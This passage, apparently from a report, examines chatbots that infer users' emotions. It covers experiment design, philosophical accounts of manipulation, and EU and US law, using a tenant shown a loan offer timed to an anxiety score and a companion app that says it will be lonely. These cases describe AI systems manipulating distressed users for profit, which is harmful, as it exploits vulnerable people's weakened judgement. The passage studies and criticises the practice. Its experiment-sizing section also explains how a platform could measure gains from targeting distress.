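|---|---|---|---|
| Only those who are really anxious | 10% | 14% | 1,030 |
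| Everyone the detector flags | 10% | 11.6% | 5,900 |
| All users | 10% | 10.4% | 90,000 |

The comparison should include only flagged people, because unflagged people see the same offer in both arms and would only add noise. The researchers would have to score about 47,000 conversations to find 5,900 flagged people for each of the two arms. To show that the anxious wording works better on flagged people than on everyone else, they would need about 26,000 people in each of four groups, because they would be estimating the difference between two small differences.

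A typical academic experiment could miss the effect partly because it has too few participants. With 400 people per arm, the system would flag only about 100 in each, and the researchers could reliably detect only an increase from 10% to about 25% or more. Even with 5,900 flagged people per arm, an estimated effect of zero would not rule out a gain of about one percentage point, which could be worth a great deal to a large seller.

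An advertising platform could collect the data far more easily. To detect a rise from 1% to 1.2% in the share of flagged users who buy, it would need about 43,000 of them in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's weekly users. For a random group of users, it could stop its optimiser from bidding more as a conversation's distress score rises, then compare their purchases, refunds and complaints with those of everyone else. This would not require writing any new advertisements for anxious people.

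## Deciding whether a use is support, persuasion or manipulation

An experiment might show that acting on the tenant's anxiety sells more loans, but that would not prove the practice wrong, because a good debt adviser also changes what anxious people do. An assessor has to judge how the behaviour was changed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates two questions: which kinds of influence are manipulative, and when and why manipulation is wrong. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about how to describe influence that is neither. Few think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. A common view is that it always needs a justification but is occasionally justified, as it might be when an interrogator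 has to manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

Shen and colleagues make the same separation in the scheme behind their PUPPET experiment. They first ask whether an influence is hidden, exploits a vulnerability or targets an individual. They then ask who benefits, how vulnerable the person is, and whether the person could undo the result.

### Four accounts of manipulation

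The simplest test is whether the influence is hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed it in 2019. In the fuller version, which the legal scholar Sunstein quotes in *Defining Manipulation* (2025), a manipulator covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. A loan offer that appears at 1:40 a.m. because of an anxiety score fits this description well. The tenant can see the advertisement and the word "Sponsored", but not why it appeared then.

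Open guilt trips are the usual counterexample to the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Sunstein's grandmother once told Sunstein's mother, "You really should visit us. We'll probably die soon." Sunstein's mother felt manipulated, although she understood what was going on. Defenders of the view can reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip can weigh it like any other consideration, so it is pressure and not manipulation. That reply is consistent, but it implies that a companion app that openly pleads with users to stay isn't manipulating them either. Other philosophers look for hidden intentions instead. That test would not count the grandmother's remark as manipulation, because Sunstein's mother knew what her mother-in-law wanted, but it might count the app's plea, because users may not realise that it serves the company's usage figures.

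In *Manipulative Actions*, the philosopher Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from their ideals, as the manipulator understands those ideals. Ideally, beliefs are true and relevant, desires follow what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

This works well for emotional charity appeals. Someone who describes starving children vividly, so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight, is not manipulating the listener, even though the appeal relies on sadness. A charity is manipulating its donors if it raises money for a good cause without mentioning that most of the money goes on salaries and other overheads, even if everything it says is true.

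Another of Noggle's examples is closer to the rent case. Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job, because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. Her fear is reasonable but has nothing to do with the holidays. The tenant's fear is relevant to the decision about a loan. Suppose the landlord charges $40 for paying a week late and the loan would cost $120. A tenant who can think only about Friday might take the loan, and a lender that counts on this is making the deadline seem more important than it is. But if the landlord is about to start eviction proceedings, the same fear is proportionate and the loan may be worth $120. The lender's system can't tell which situation the tenant is in, because it scores the fear but has no information about the lease.

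Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account the most significant influencer-centered one. It is difficult for an assessor to use because whether an act counts as manipulation depends entirely on the influencer's intention. Noggle accepts that a sincere advertiser does not manipulate, even if the advertiser is wrong about the product, and that outsiders can seldom be sure what a stranger intends. This makes the account hard to apply to a company with thousands of employees, who may not all intend the same thing.

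In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection. The 2025 version of this definition refers to influence that "does not respect" this capacity. Reminding someone that a bill is due is not manipulation on this account. A credit card advertisement that shows a low introductory rate beside pictures of happy, elegant people is a harder case, because it directs attention away from the high rate that follows. Sunstein suggests that a justified feeling of betrayal afterwards is often the mark of manipulation.

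Some decisions, however, ought to involve feelings. In one of Sunstein's examples, a teenager cries when her mother says she can't come to the school play. If the tears are sincere, the mother learns something she needs to know, but if the girl is faking them, she is manipulating her mother. Barnhill (2016) objects that manipulation only sometimes works by undermining deliberation, and Sunstein agrees that no single definition covers every case. For example, a seducer can manipulate someone into falling in love, which people rarely do through deliberation. This matters for companion apps because they influence users' attachment more than their decisions.

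In 1999 the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar described how companies profit from biases that most people share, such as reading $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10. In *Digital Market Manipulation*, Calo (2014) argues that companies can now find the limits of each person's self-control, reach that person at any hour, and even trigger moments of weakness. One marketing study claimed that women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised companies to sell beauty products in these "prime vulnerability moments". Calo also imagines a doughnut shop that texts a dieter when he is least able to resist, and the text need not contain anything false.

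Using a person's known weakness does not by itself make an advertisement manipulative. A smoker who wants to quit might be glad to see an advertisement for nicotine patches just as a craving peaks. The seller is using the craving for profit, but in a way that helps the smoker quit. Calo is concerned with companies that exploit the limits of people's ability to pursue their own interests, so an assessor who applies this account needs some idea of what those interests are.

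These writers mostly had human manipulators in mind, but an optimiser can produce manipulative tactics that nobody chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses. Some philosophers would drop the requirement of intent, and others would say that the software manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether the method shows people any reasons for what they do. His account is the most useful in an audit, because an auditor can find out whether a company ever checked if its loan advertisements were shown disproportionately to distressed users.

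### "Emotional appeals are ordinary marketing"

Advertisers have long appealed to feelings, and on one view they should be faulted only for deception. Sunstein's 2015 article opens with a scene from the TV series *Mad Men* in which an advertising man presents a Kodak slide projector as a time machine that takes people back to a happier home. Sunstein considers this manipulation, but mild and fairly harmless. The philosopher Robert Arrington argued that advertising very seldom manipulates anyone, and Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence that critics exaggerate its power.

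Deception is also easier to test for than manipulation, because an investigator can compare a claim with the facts. A general rule against manipulation would leave honest sellers unsure what was allowed. Critics of sales practices can be condescending, too. Someone who calls a loan manipulative because no sensible person would accept it may never have urgently needed $400. Sarah Skwire made a similar complaint about the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who had described many common sales practices as manipulative.

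Calo's best challenge to this position is to ask how putting impulse purchases beside a till differs from texting people an offer when they are at their most impulsive. Everybody in the queue sees the same chocolate and knows why it is there, whereas the seller times the text using what it knows about the one person who receives it. A rule against deception would not help, because neither a text reading "Rent due before payday?" nor a companion chatbot's "You're leaving already?" contains a false statement.

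Good car salespeople have always read customers' faces, as a defender can point out, but a customer in a showroom can see who is studying them and can walk out. The tenant has no idea that the advertisement depends on a score. The defender can also fairly say that the size of the harm is uncertain, because nobody has yet measured how much inferring a person's emotional state adds to sales.

A company can't avoid affecting people's moods, since every reply has some tone, but that doesn't justify choosing the tone that sells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded subway train. A passenger on his way to a job interview can't help bumping into people, but he isn't entitled to push a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

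### "The purpose decides"

On a second view, a company may infer emotion to benefit the user but not to sell. Noggle's point that the same technique can be therapy or brainwashing, depending on where the practitioner means to lead the other person, supports this view. A chatbot that begs a suicidal user to keep talking until a helpline answers applies much the same pressure as a companion chatbot that begs for company, but few people would object to the first. Martin (2022), in *Manipulation, Privacy, & Choice*, argues that if a company knows people's weaknesses and can reach them as they decide, regulators should ensure that its interests match those people's, without waiting for proof that it has abused its position.

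Good intentions can be used to excuse manipulation. Suppose a company believes that a tenant ought to live somewhere cheaper, and its chatbot heightens the tenant's fear of eviction until they give notice. The move might improve the tenant's finances, but they would still have grounds for complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a friend who manipulates a woman into sticking to her own decision to leave an abusive partner. Even in that case, helping her honestly would have been better. Sunstein considers this kind of help suspect because it fails to treat people with respect and because people usually know more about their own lives than the person steering them.

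The best reply is to judge a use by the user's own purpose rather than the company's idea of what is good for them. That would rule out frightening the tenant into moving. It would also correct the second half of the position. Some sales, like the boiler repair mentioned earlier, serve the buyer too, and a sale becomes suspect when the profit depends on the buyer choosing badly.

### "They agreed to it"

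People often consent to having their emotions influenced. They pay to see films that make them cry, and a smoker may hire somebody to make cigarettes seem disgusting. Sunstein writes that if someone objects to manipulation out of respect for persons, a central question is whether the person consented or whether the influencer could reasonably infer consent. On this view, an adult who wants offers that suit their mood should be able to have them. If the tenant has asked to hear about cheaper credit whenever they are worried about bills, a company that refuses because the tenant is vulnerable overrides a choice the tenant made calmly.

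Gross and van Kolfschooten, in *Advertising to the distressed*, explain why consent to a chatbot's terms is rarely like this. The terms are long, companies usually opt users in by default, and some advertising may still be personalised after a user turns personalisation off. Many people who confide in chatbots also can't get adequate mental health care elsewhere, so refusing may mean going without support. Gross and van Kolfschooten warn that a company could label such a person something like a "stress reactor" and then sell them sleep supplements or an expensive therapy app. The privacy policies they quote, from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Character.AI, give the companies wide freedom to use or share data, but aren't evidence that any of the four builds such profiles.

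Consent is also a weaker justification when it comes from someone in distress. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation can invalidate consent. If the chatbot asks at 1:40 a.m. whether the tenant would like "personalised help with money", the anxiety that makes the loan tempting also makes the tenant likely to press "yes". The company could not rely on that consent to justify the loan offer.

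Those who favour consent can reply that these are faults in how companies ask. A company could ask in the afternoon, name the exact use, keep the question separate from access to the chatbot, and ask again after three months. Users could also set limits while calm, for example by choosing never to see loan offers late at night. This reply is convincing for consent that people give in advance and can withdraw, but much less so for disclosure at the moment of the offer, because "Sponsored" labels barely reduced persuasion in the book experiment.

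The accounts of manipulation also differ on whether disclosure ends it. If manipulation has to be hidden, a company that tells the tenant "we chose this offer because you seem anxious" has stopped manipulating them. Noggle argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, because people can know that someone is tempting them or playing on their emotions and still give in.

### "Nobody asked for the inference"

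The fourth position is that the wrong occurs earlier, in the inference itself. Calo retells the story of the American retailer Target, which used customers' purchase histories to work out which of them were pregnant and apparently then sent them baby advertisements disguised among other offers. The customers had told Target only what they wanted to buy. Even if Target had never sent an advertisement, it would have learned something that each woman might have wanted to tell her family first. Reading a friend's diary wrongs the friend in the same way, whether or not the reader ever mentions it.

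The philosopher Sophie Gibert's work suggests one way to support this position. She argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it violates some other right. If people have a right to decide who learns how they feel, a company could violate that right without affecting what they buy.

As a general rule, though, this would forbid ordinary kindness. People notice each other's moods without asking permission, and would think badly of a friend who didn't notice. A language model that answers a worried message gently has responded to the worry, whether or not it labelled the emotion. Besides, someone who tells a chatbot "I can't sleep", as the tenant did, has given it something to respond to.

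A narrower version survives this objection, because responding to what a person has chosen to say differs from compiling a record of what they have not said. The tenant chose to mention the rent and the lack of sleep, but did not choose to share their backspace rate. A company could therefore let its chatbot reply gently without asking, but would need permission to analyse typing rhythm or store a score such as "anxious about money, 0.8". This version is easier to defend and would still require many products to change.

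### What the public accepts

Bakir and colleagues asked a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults about several uses of emotion profiling. One question described a toy that listens for emotion in a child's voice, then adapts its play or tries to cheer the child up. Respondents were divided on the toy as a source of fun, with 38% comfortable, 34% uncomfortable and 28% unsure. But 68% were concerned about where the emotion data would go, for instance to advertisers trying to sell the child more toys, and 63% were concerned about what the toy might say or advise.

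People were less comfortable with fake videos and automated accounts that add emotional force to political or social messages. 19% were comfortable with them and 59% were not. The share who were comfortable was higher among younger adults than older ones, but still well under half.

The toy results suggest that many people judge by purpose, because the same inference met much more resistance when advertisers were involved. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since people agree more easily that they "would have concerns" than that they "would be comfortable", and the question mentioned advertisers. The toy was also for children, so the figures are only a rough guide to what adults would accept for themselves.

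In the ten focus groups that Bakir and colleagues held before the survey, participants in every category disliked having software profile their emotions, even when it made content more useful. "It's a human emotion. We own it," one of them said. Others were relaxed about it, including a woman who liked the advertisements Facebook chose for her. Another participant thought everything depended on what the company used the data for.

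People can also object to attempts to influence their emotions when nobody is selling anything. In 2012 Facebook researchers altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer positive posts, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer negative ones. Sunstein attributes the alarm that followed to people realising that a platform could manipulate its users' feelings whenever it wanted.

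### Five questions to ask about a use

Philosophers may never agree on a definition of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen argues that it has no sharp boundary, only clearer and less clear cases. Barnhill has suggested that in applied ethics, defining manipulation often matters less than identifying the feature that makes people suspicious and asking whether it is a problem. An assessor can do this with five questions, which draw on all four accounts.

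1. **Whose goal does it serve?** The assessor can ask whether the company would do the same thing at the same moment if nobody paid it and the user's time earned it nothing.
2. **Would the tactic survive disclosure?** It helps to write out the sentence that the product would have to display, such as "We are showing you this loan because you seem too anxious to sleep." If the company would expect to lose the sale by displaying it, the tactic depends on concealment.
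3. **Does it need the person to be in a weakened state?** A company can test this by holding some offers back until the next morning. If people accept them as readily after a night's sleep, the offer did not depend on their exhaustion.
4. **Can the person refuse?** This covers the inference as well as the offer. A person who can decline the loan but can't stop the scoring has refused only half of it.
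5. **Who bears the cost of error?** The assessor should count wrong labels and bad outcomes separately, because an accurate label can also lead to harm.

A more accurate anxiety detector would improve referrals to debt advice but make targeted loan offers more dangerous. If a detector is right about 38 of every 100 people it flags, referring all 100 to debt advice might annoy some of the 62 who are not anxious. If all 100 received loan offers instead, most of those 62 would ignore them. The worst harm would fall on some of the 38 anxious people, who might borrow in a panic.

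### Five uses of the rent example

The first four uses follow the tenant's message about Friday's rent. In the first, the chatbot suggests listing the bills due before payday and marking the ones that can wait. In the second, it mentions a free debt-advice service that pays the company nothing. The third is a labelled advertisement for a budgeting app, selected because the conversation is about money. The fourth is a loan offer that appears because the tenant's anxiety score is high. In the fifth, the tenant types "going to bed" to a companion app, which replies that the companion will be lonely without them.

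| Use | Whose goal? | Survives disclosure? | Needs a weakened state? | Can the person refuse? | Who bears the cost of error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgeting tip | The tenant's | Yes | No | Yes, by ignoring it | The tenant, who reads a line they didn't need |
| Free debt-advice referral | The tenant's | Yes | No | Yes, by ignoring it | The tenant, who may feel patronised |
| Labelled budgeting-app advertisement | The advertiser's, and perhaps the tenant's | Yes | No | The app, yes; advertising, perhaps not | The tenant, up to the price of the app |
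| Loan offer timed to anxiety | The lender's and the platform's | Probably not | Yes | The loan, yes; the timing, no | The tenant, who owes the debt |
| Companion that says it will be lonely | The company's | Probably not | It needs guilt or attachment | Yes, but only by feeling unkind | The user, in lost sleep and possibly dependence |

The budgeting tip and the referral do well on these questions, while the loan offer and the companion do badly. The accounts agree only about the tip and the referral.

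| Use | Hidden influence | Noggle | Sunstein | Calo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgeting tip | Not manipulation | Not manipulation if sincere | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Free debt-advice referral | Not manipulation | Not manipulation if sincere | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Labelled budgeting-app advertisement | Not manipulation if the label gives the real reason | Not manipulation if the seller believes in the app | Mild at most, if it mainly sells a feeling | Not manipulation while it follows the subject alone |
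| Loan offer timed to anxiety | Manipulation | Depends on what the lender intends | Manipulation, to the degree that it cuts deliberation short | A central case |
| Companion that says it will be lonely | Disputed, because the plea is open but its purpose may not be | Manipulation if the company means to cause undeserved guilt | Manipulation | Manipulation if the company does it for profit |

Small changes to the loan offer show where the accounts differ. If the lender discloses the anxiety score, the influence is no longer hidden, but Calo would still object because the offer reaches the tenant when they are most vulnerable. If the lender's staff sincerely believe that the loan is the tenant's best option, Noggle would not call it manipulation, even if they are wrong. If the offer states the total cost, compares it with the landlord's late fee and can't be accepted until morning, Sunstein's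 objection is much weaker. A lender that made all of these changes would have a much better product, and would learn how many of its sales had depended on the timing of the offer.

The four positions divide over the companion in a less obvious way. Someone who objects only to deception might allow the loan offer, if its terms were accurate, and condemn the companion, because the company has no good reason to believe its chatbot will be lonely overnight. Someone who relies on consent might accept both, if the tenant had asked for loan offers and the companion's user had chosen a clingy character for fun. But that user should be able to switch the clinginess off at bedtime without arguing with the character.

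The chatbot does not need to infer the tenant's emotions to offer the budgeting tip or the referral, because the tenant has mentioned rent and a deadline. People who object to unrequested inference can therefore accept both. The tip and the referral would be just as useful to a calm tenant, so a company that says it needs an anxiety score to provide them should have to explain what the score adds.

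The labelled advertisement needs the most monitoring after launch, because the optimiser could learn to target users who sound desperate. The advertisement would then have the same main fault as the loan offer, even though nobody had edited it.

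## What the law permits and forbids

If a company times a loan offer for when a tenant is anxious, the rules that apply depend on where the tenant lives and how the company detected the anxiety. The European Union's AI Act makes the sharpest distinction, because its rules on emotion recognition cover emotions inferred from the rhythm of someone's typing but not from the words they type. Laws on personal data, consumer protection and lending can apply to both kinds of inference.

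### Typing rhythm is biometric data and words are not

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data is personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Faces and voices clearly qualify. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #25* (2025), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance, adds keystroke patterns. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that later draft guidance also counts click patterns, eye tracking and heartbeats. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* notes that written text falls outside the definition.

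A system that combines text with typing rhythm falls under the Act's emotion recognition rules. In the earlier scoring example, leaving out the tenant's backspace rate would lower the score only from 0.80 to 0.74. A company could therefore avoid those rules by removing one feature, with little change to its product.

Lawyers also dispute how broadly the AI Act defines biometric data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, counts data as biometric only if it allows or confirms someone's unique identification. The AI Act omits this condition, and the Commission treats its definition as the broader one. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* objects that, under the Act's recital 14, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. A vendor could use this argument if its typing data were too crude to identify anyone. A daily backspace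 rate might be too crude, but a full log of key timings probably isn't, since researchers use such logs to recognise people.

Whether a system counts as emotion recognition under the EU AI Act also depends on what it infers. The Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that infers only that someone is tired isn't recognising an emotion. A company can't avoid the rules by calling anger an "attitude", because the Commission treats an angry attitude as an emotion. The definition also covers "intentions", but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines define the word. On a literal reading, a shop that predicts from click patterns whether someone is about to buy might be running an emotion recognition system, even if it isn't trying to infer feelings.

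### At work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers recruitment and remote work. The medical exception does not extend to general monitoring of stress or burnout, so an employer cannot justify a stress score based on mouse movements by calling it a well-being programme.

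The ban protects workers and students but not customers. It prohibits a call centre from using voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but not from tracking its customers' anger. Shrishak (2025), in *EU's AI Act*, calls this "displeasing" and stresses that the practice may still be unlawful, for instance if the company has no legal basis for processing the customers' biometric data.

Commentators disagree about whether the ban covers intentions, such as an employee's plan to resign. The article mentions only emotions, and the Future of Privacy Forum concludes that intentions seem to be left out. However, the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describe the ban as covering systems that identify or infer "emotions or intentions", and Freshfields and the Dutch data protection authority both read the guidelines as including intentions.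 But the same guidelines call for a narrow reading of all the Act's bans, and they don't bind the courts. An employer that predicts resignations from faces on video calls is taking a considerable risk even if the ban leaves out intentions, because a system that detects unhappiness as a step in its prediction has inferred an emotion.

An employer could run software over staff messages to find unhappy employees without breaching this ban, because the software analyses words rather than biometric data. The employer would still have to comply with data protection and employment law. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer calls, and ordered it to stop the emotion analysis. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and didn't need to classify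 it as biometric. The case predates the AI Act, and its reasoning could also apply to text.

### Everywhere else in the EU

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but regulated. Since 2 August 2026, companies that use such a system have had to tell everyone exposed to it, including children. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) explains that the notice must be clear and come no later than the first exposure. It suggests a pop-up before a computer game begins, telling players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. A chatbot that inferred emotion from typing rhythm would need a similar notice.

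The AI Act does not require the notice to explain why the company is detecting emotions. "This app detects your emotions from how you type" would probably be enough, even if the purpose was to sell loans. The GDPR separately requires the company to disclose its purposes, and the Commission notes that giving notice doesn't make an otherwise unlawful use lawful.

The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk. Its high-risk rules require risk management, good data governance and human oversight, and a provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. That last duty would help an assessor given a vendor's "95%" with no explanation of what it measures. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It delayed the high-risk duties for these systems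 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). As of December 2026, people are entitled to know that a system is reading their emotions, but the provider does not yet have to meet the Act's standards for how well it does so.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of what will count as high-risk. One is a call centre that uses AI to detect anger in customers' voices and decide when to bring in a human agent. Another is a smartwatch that estimates its wearer's mood, even if only the wearer sees the result. A supportive purpose therefore doesn't exempt a product. Companion chatbots that work only with language are not specifically high-risk, but those that infer emotions from a user's voice or video may be.

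Under the draft, a system that a shop uses to guess a customer's gender from keystrokes and personalise advertising is not high-risk, because gender isn't a sensitive characteristic under the relevant GDPR article. The system would be high-risk if it used the same keystrokes to guess that the customer was anxious.

### The ban on manipulation

Two of the AI Act's bans apply whatever signals a system uses. The first concerns manipulative techniques, and an authority has to establish all four of these points:

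1. Someone has placed an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

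The Commission's view is that a system can breach the ban by learning manipulative techniques from its training data or from feedback, whatever its provider intended. The word "purposefully" in the second point therefore does not exempt an optimising system that learns to find anxious people without anyone intending it to. A provider has a better defence if the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken suitable steps to prevent harm.

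The European Commission's guidelines classify as manipulative a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions in order to offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. They contrast it with a company that openly analyses customers' emotions to improve its support. Secrecy therefore matters legally in Europe, although philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden.

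The third point requires the kind of evidence that experiments provide. In the earlier illustration, the loan advertisement changed the behaviour of only one anxious applicant in six. An authority has to show a plausible link between the technique and a substantial effect on people's decisions, but it doesn't have to prove that a particular person was one of those affected. It normally considers an average member of the targeted group, but can look at specific individuals if the manipulation is highly personalised.

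Significant harm is the hardest element to prove for a small loan. The Act does not define it, and the Commission recommends considering how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, how it accumulates, and how vulnerable the affected people are. A tenant who takes a $120 loan to avoid a $40 late fee is $80 worse off, which alone is unlikely to count as significant harm. The case is much stronger if the same system gets the tenant to borrow every month until they can't repay, or does this to thousands of people in arrears.

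The significant harm threshold also leaves many companion apps outside the ban. The Commission's examples of systems unlikely to cause such harm include a companion that uses emotional cues to keep people more engaged, provided it doesn't foster unhealthy attachment or dependence. A chatbot that delays a user's departure by 82 seconds, as the most effective farewell reply did, probably isn't illegal under this ban, but one that made users emotionally dependent and contributed to suicidal behaviour could be.

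### Exploiting vulnerable people

The second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Like the first, it applies only where there is material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. But an authority does not have to show that the system appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, because the ban rests on the premise that people in these groups are less able to protect themselves.

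The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't cover everyone whose distress an AI system might infer. The Commission accepts that temporary unemployment and over-indebtedness can qualify as specific economic situations under this ban. Loneliness and similar troubles don't qualify, since anyone can experience them, though exploiting them may still breach the ban on manipulation. A tenant with serious debts may therefore be covered as vulnerable while a well-paid insomniac is not, even though a distress detector would be more likely to flag the insomniac.

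In one of the Commission's examples, which is very close to the loan offer, an algorithm targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in a dire financial situation, exploiting their possible despair. By contrast, a system that disproportionately affects poor people only because of biased training data does not automatically breach the ban. That changes if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause significant harm, but does nothing.

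A company is unlikely to protect itself by not checking where its loan advertisements appear, because the Commission also considers whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

Ordinary advertising is not inherently manipulative under either ban. Sellers may personalise advertisements to people's preferences if they avoid the forbidden techniques, and lenders may use a client's age or economic situation to protect and support vulnerable people. Inferring emotions is not forbidden in itself either. The guidelines describe a music service that recommends songs to suit users' moods, while limiting how many depressing ones they hear, as unlikely to cause significant harm.

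Breaking either ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national authority. Much still depends on how authorities and courts read the wording of the bans. Shrishak observes that it will be years before the EU's Court of Justice interprets the Act.

### European laws that can reach words

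The GDPR applies to an inferred emotional state as soon as a company links it to an identifiable person, even if the inference is wrong. Automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation, health or behaviour counts as "profiling". The company needs a legal basis for profiling and must tell the person about it. The person can request a copy of the inferred data. They can also object to its use for direct marketing, and the company must then stop using it for that purpose.

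Stricter rules apply to special-category data, which includes health data but does not explicitly include emotions. A score for suicidal thinking is almost certainly health data. A label such as "anxious about money, 0.8" is less clear, because worry over an unpaid bill isn't a medical condition. The Court of Justice has tended to read the category broadly. In 2022 it held that data can qualify if it reveals something sensitive indirectly, and in 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data even though the buyer might have been ordering for somebody else. A company that labels users "depressed" therefore can't safely argue that the label falls outside the category because it is only a guess.

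If anxiety scores count as health data, using them for advertising would in practice require the user's explicit consent. If they don't, the company might argue that it has a legitimate interest in advertising, but that would be difficult too. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that a large social network could not rely on legitimate interest to build advertising profiles from what users did elsewhere online. The judgment does not settle the question for chats, which happen within the service, although a tenant who confides in a chatbot has probably disclosed more than most browsing histories would.

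The GDPR also restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Choosing an advertisement usually has no such effect, but European data protection authorities described a possible exception in their 2018 guidelines on profiling, in which people in financial difficulty regularly see advertisements for high-interest loans and may sink further into debt as a result. The guidelines predate advertising in chatbots, but they describe the same basic problem as the rent example.

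Under the ePrivacy Directive, a company generally needs consent to collect information from a user's device unless the service needs that information to work. A chatbot has to receive the message the tenant sends, but it doesn't need the timing of each keypress or the two drafts the tenant deleted.

The most relevant rule seems to be in the Digital Services Act, which forbids online platforms to show advertisements based on profiling with special-category data, even with consent, and bans all advertising to minors based on profiling. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' information to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't do that, so the rule may not cover an advertisement beneath the chatbot's reply. It would cover the same advertisement if a social network showed it in the user's feed the next day.

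Consumer law has fewer such gaps. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change a consumer's decision, whether or not they cause significant harm or use biometric data. In judging whether a practice is aggressive, authorities consider whether the trader exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the Commission gives the example of a trader that notices a teenager's vulnerable mood and uses it to time emotional advertisements.

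The trader must be aware of the misfortune, though, so a case about an optimiser could fail. The lender never sees the conversation, and perhaps nobody at the platform knows what the optimiser has learned. An authority would have to argue that a company is aware of what its system has learned to exploit, at least after reports or audits have revealed the pattern.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, should help protect borrowers. It covers many small loans that the old directive left out. Lenders must warn consumers that borrowing costs money, may not suggest that credit will improve their financial situation, and must tell them when an offer is personalised through automated processing. A lender could meet this last requirement without disclosing that it had inferred the consumer was anxious.

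The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill some of the remaining gaps. In 2024 the Commission finished a review of EU consumer law, which found problems including addictive design and personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities. The Commission consulted the public on possible measures in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the fourth quarter of 2026. A proposal creates no duties until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it, which usually takes more than a year.

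### The United States

No federal statute deals specifically with emotion inference, so the main tool is the FTC's power over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A company that promises never to use people's moods for advertising would deceive them if its system did so, and the FTC would not need to prove that anybody bought anything.

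If a company has promised nothing, an unfairness claim fits better than a deception claim. The FTC must show that the practice is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A lender would argue that the tenant can decline. The FTC could respond that the tenant can't avoid an influence they don't know about. It would still have to prove substantial injury, but a small loss to many people can be enough.

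The FTC's 2023 policy statement on biometric information covers characteristic movements, such as a person's typing pattern. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's maker and Google's parent company Alphabet, to explain how their companion chatbots make money from engagement, how they test for harm and how they use what people tell the chatbots. Such orders gather information and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

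A more specific federal standard covers loans. Since 2010, federal law has forbidden providers of consumer financial products to take unreasonable advantage of a consumer's inability to protect their own interests. This comes closer to describing the timed loan offer than anything in American AI law. Both the federal consumer finance regulator and state attorneys general can enforce it, and California has a similar ban.

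State legislatures have focused on companion chatbots and users in crisis. More than 30 states introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had passed laws by the end of July, according to JCOTS. Ten of the new laws have specific provisions for minors. JCOTS says several states focused on young people partly because a White House executive order discouraging burdensome state AI laws made an exception for child safety.

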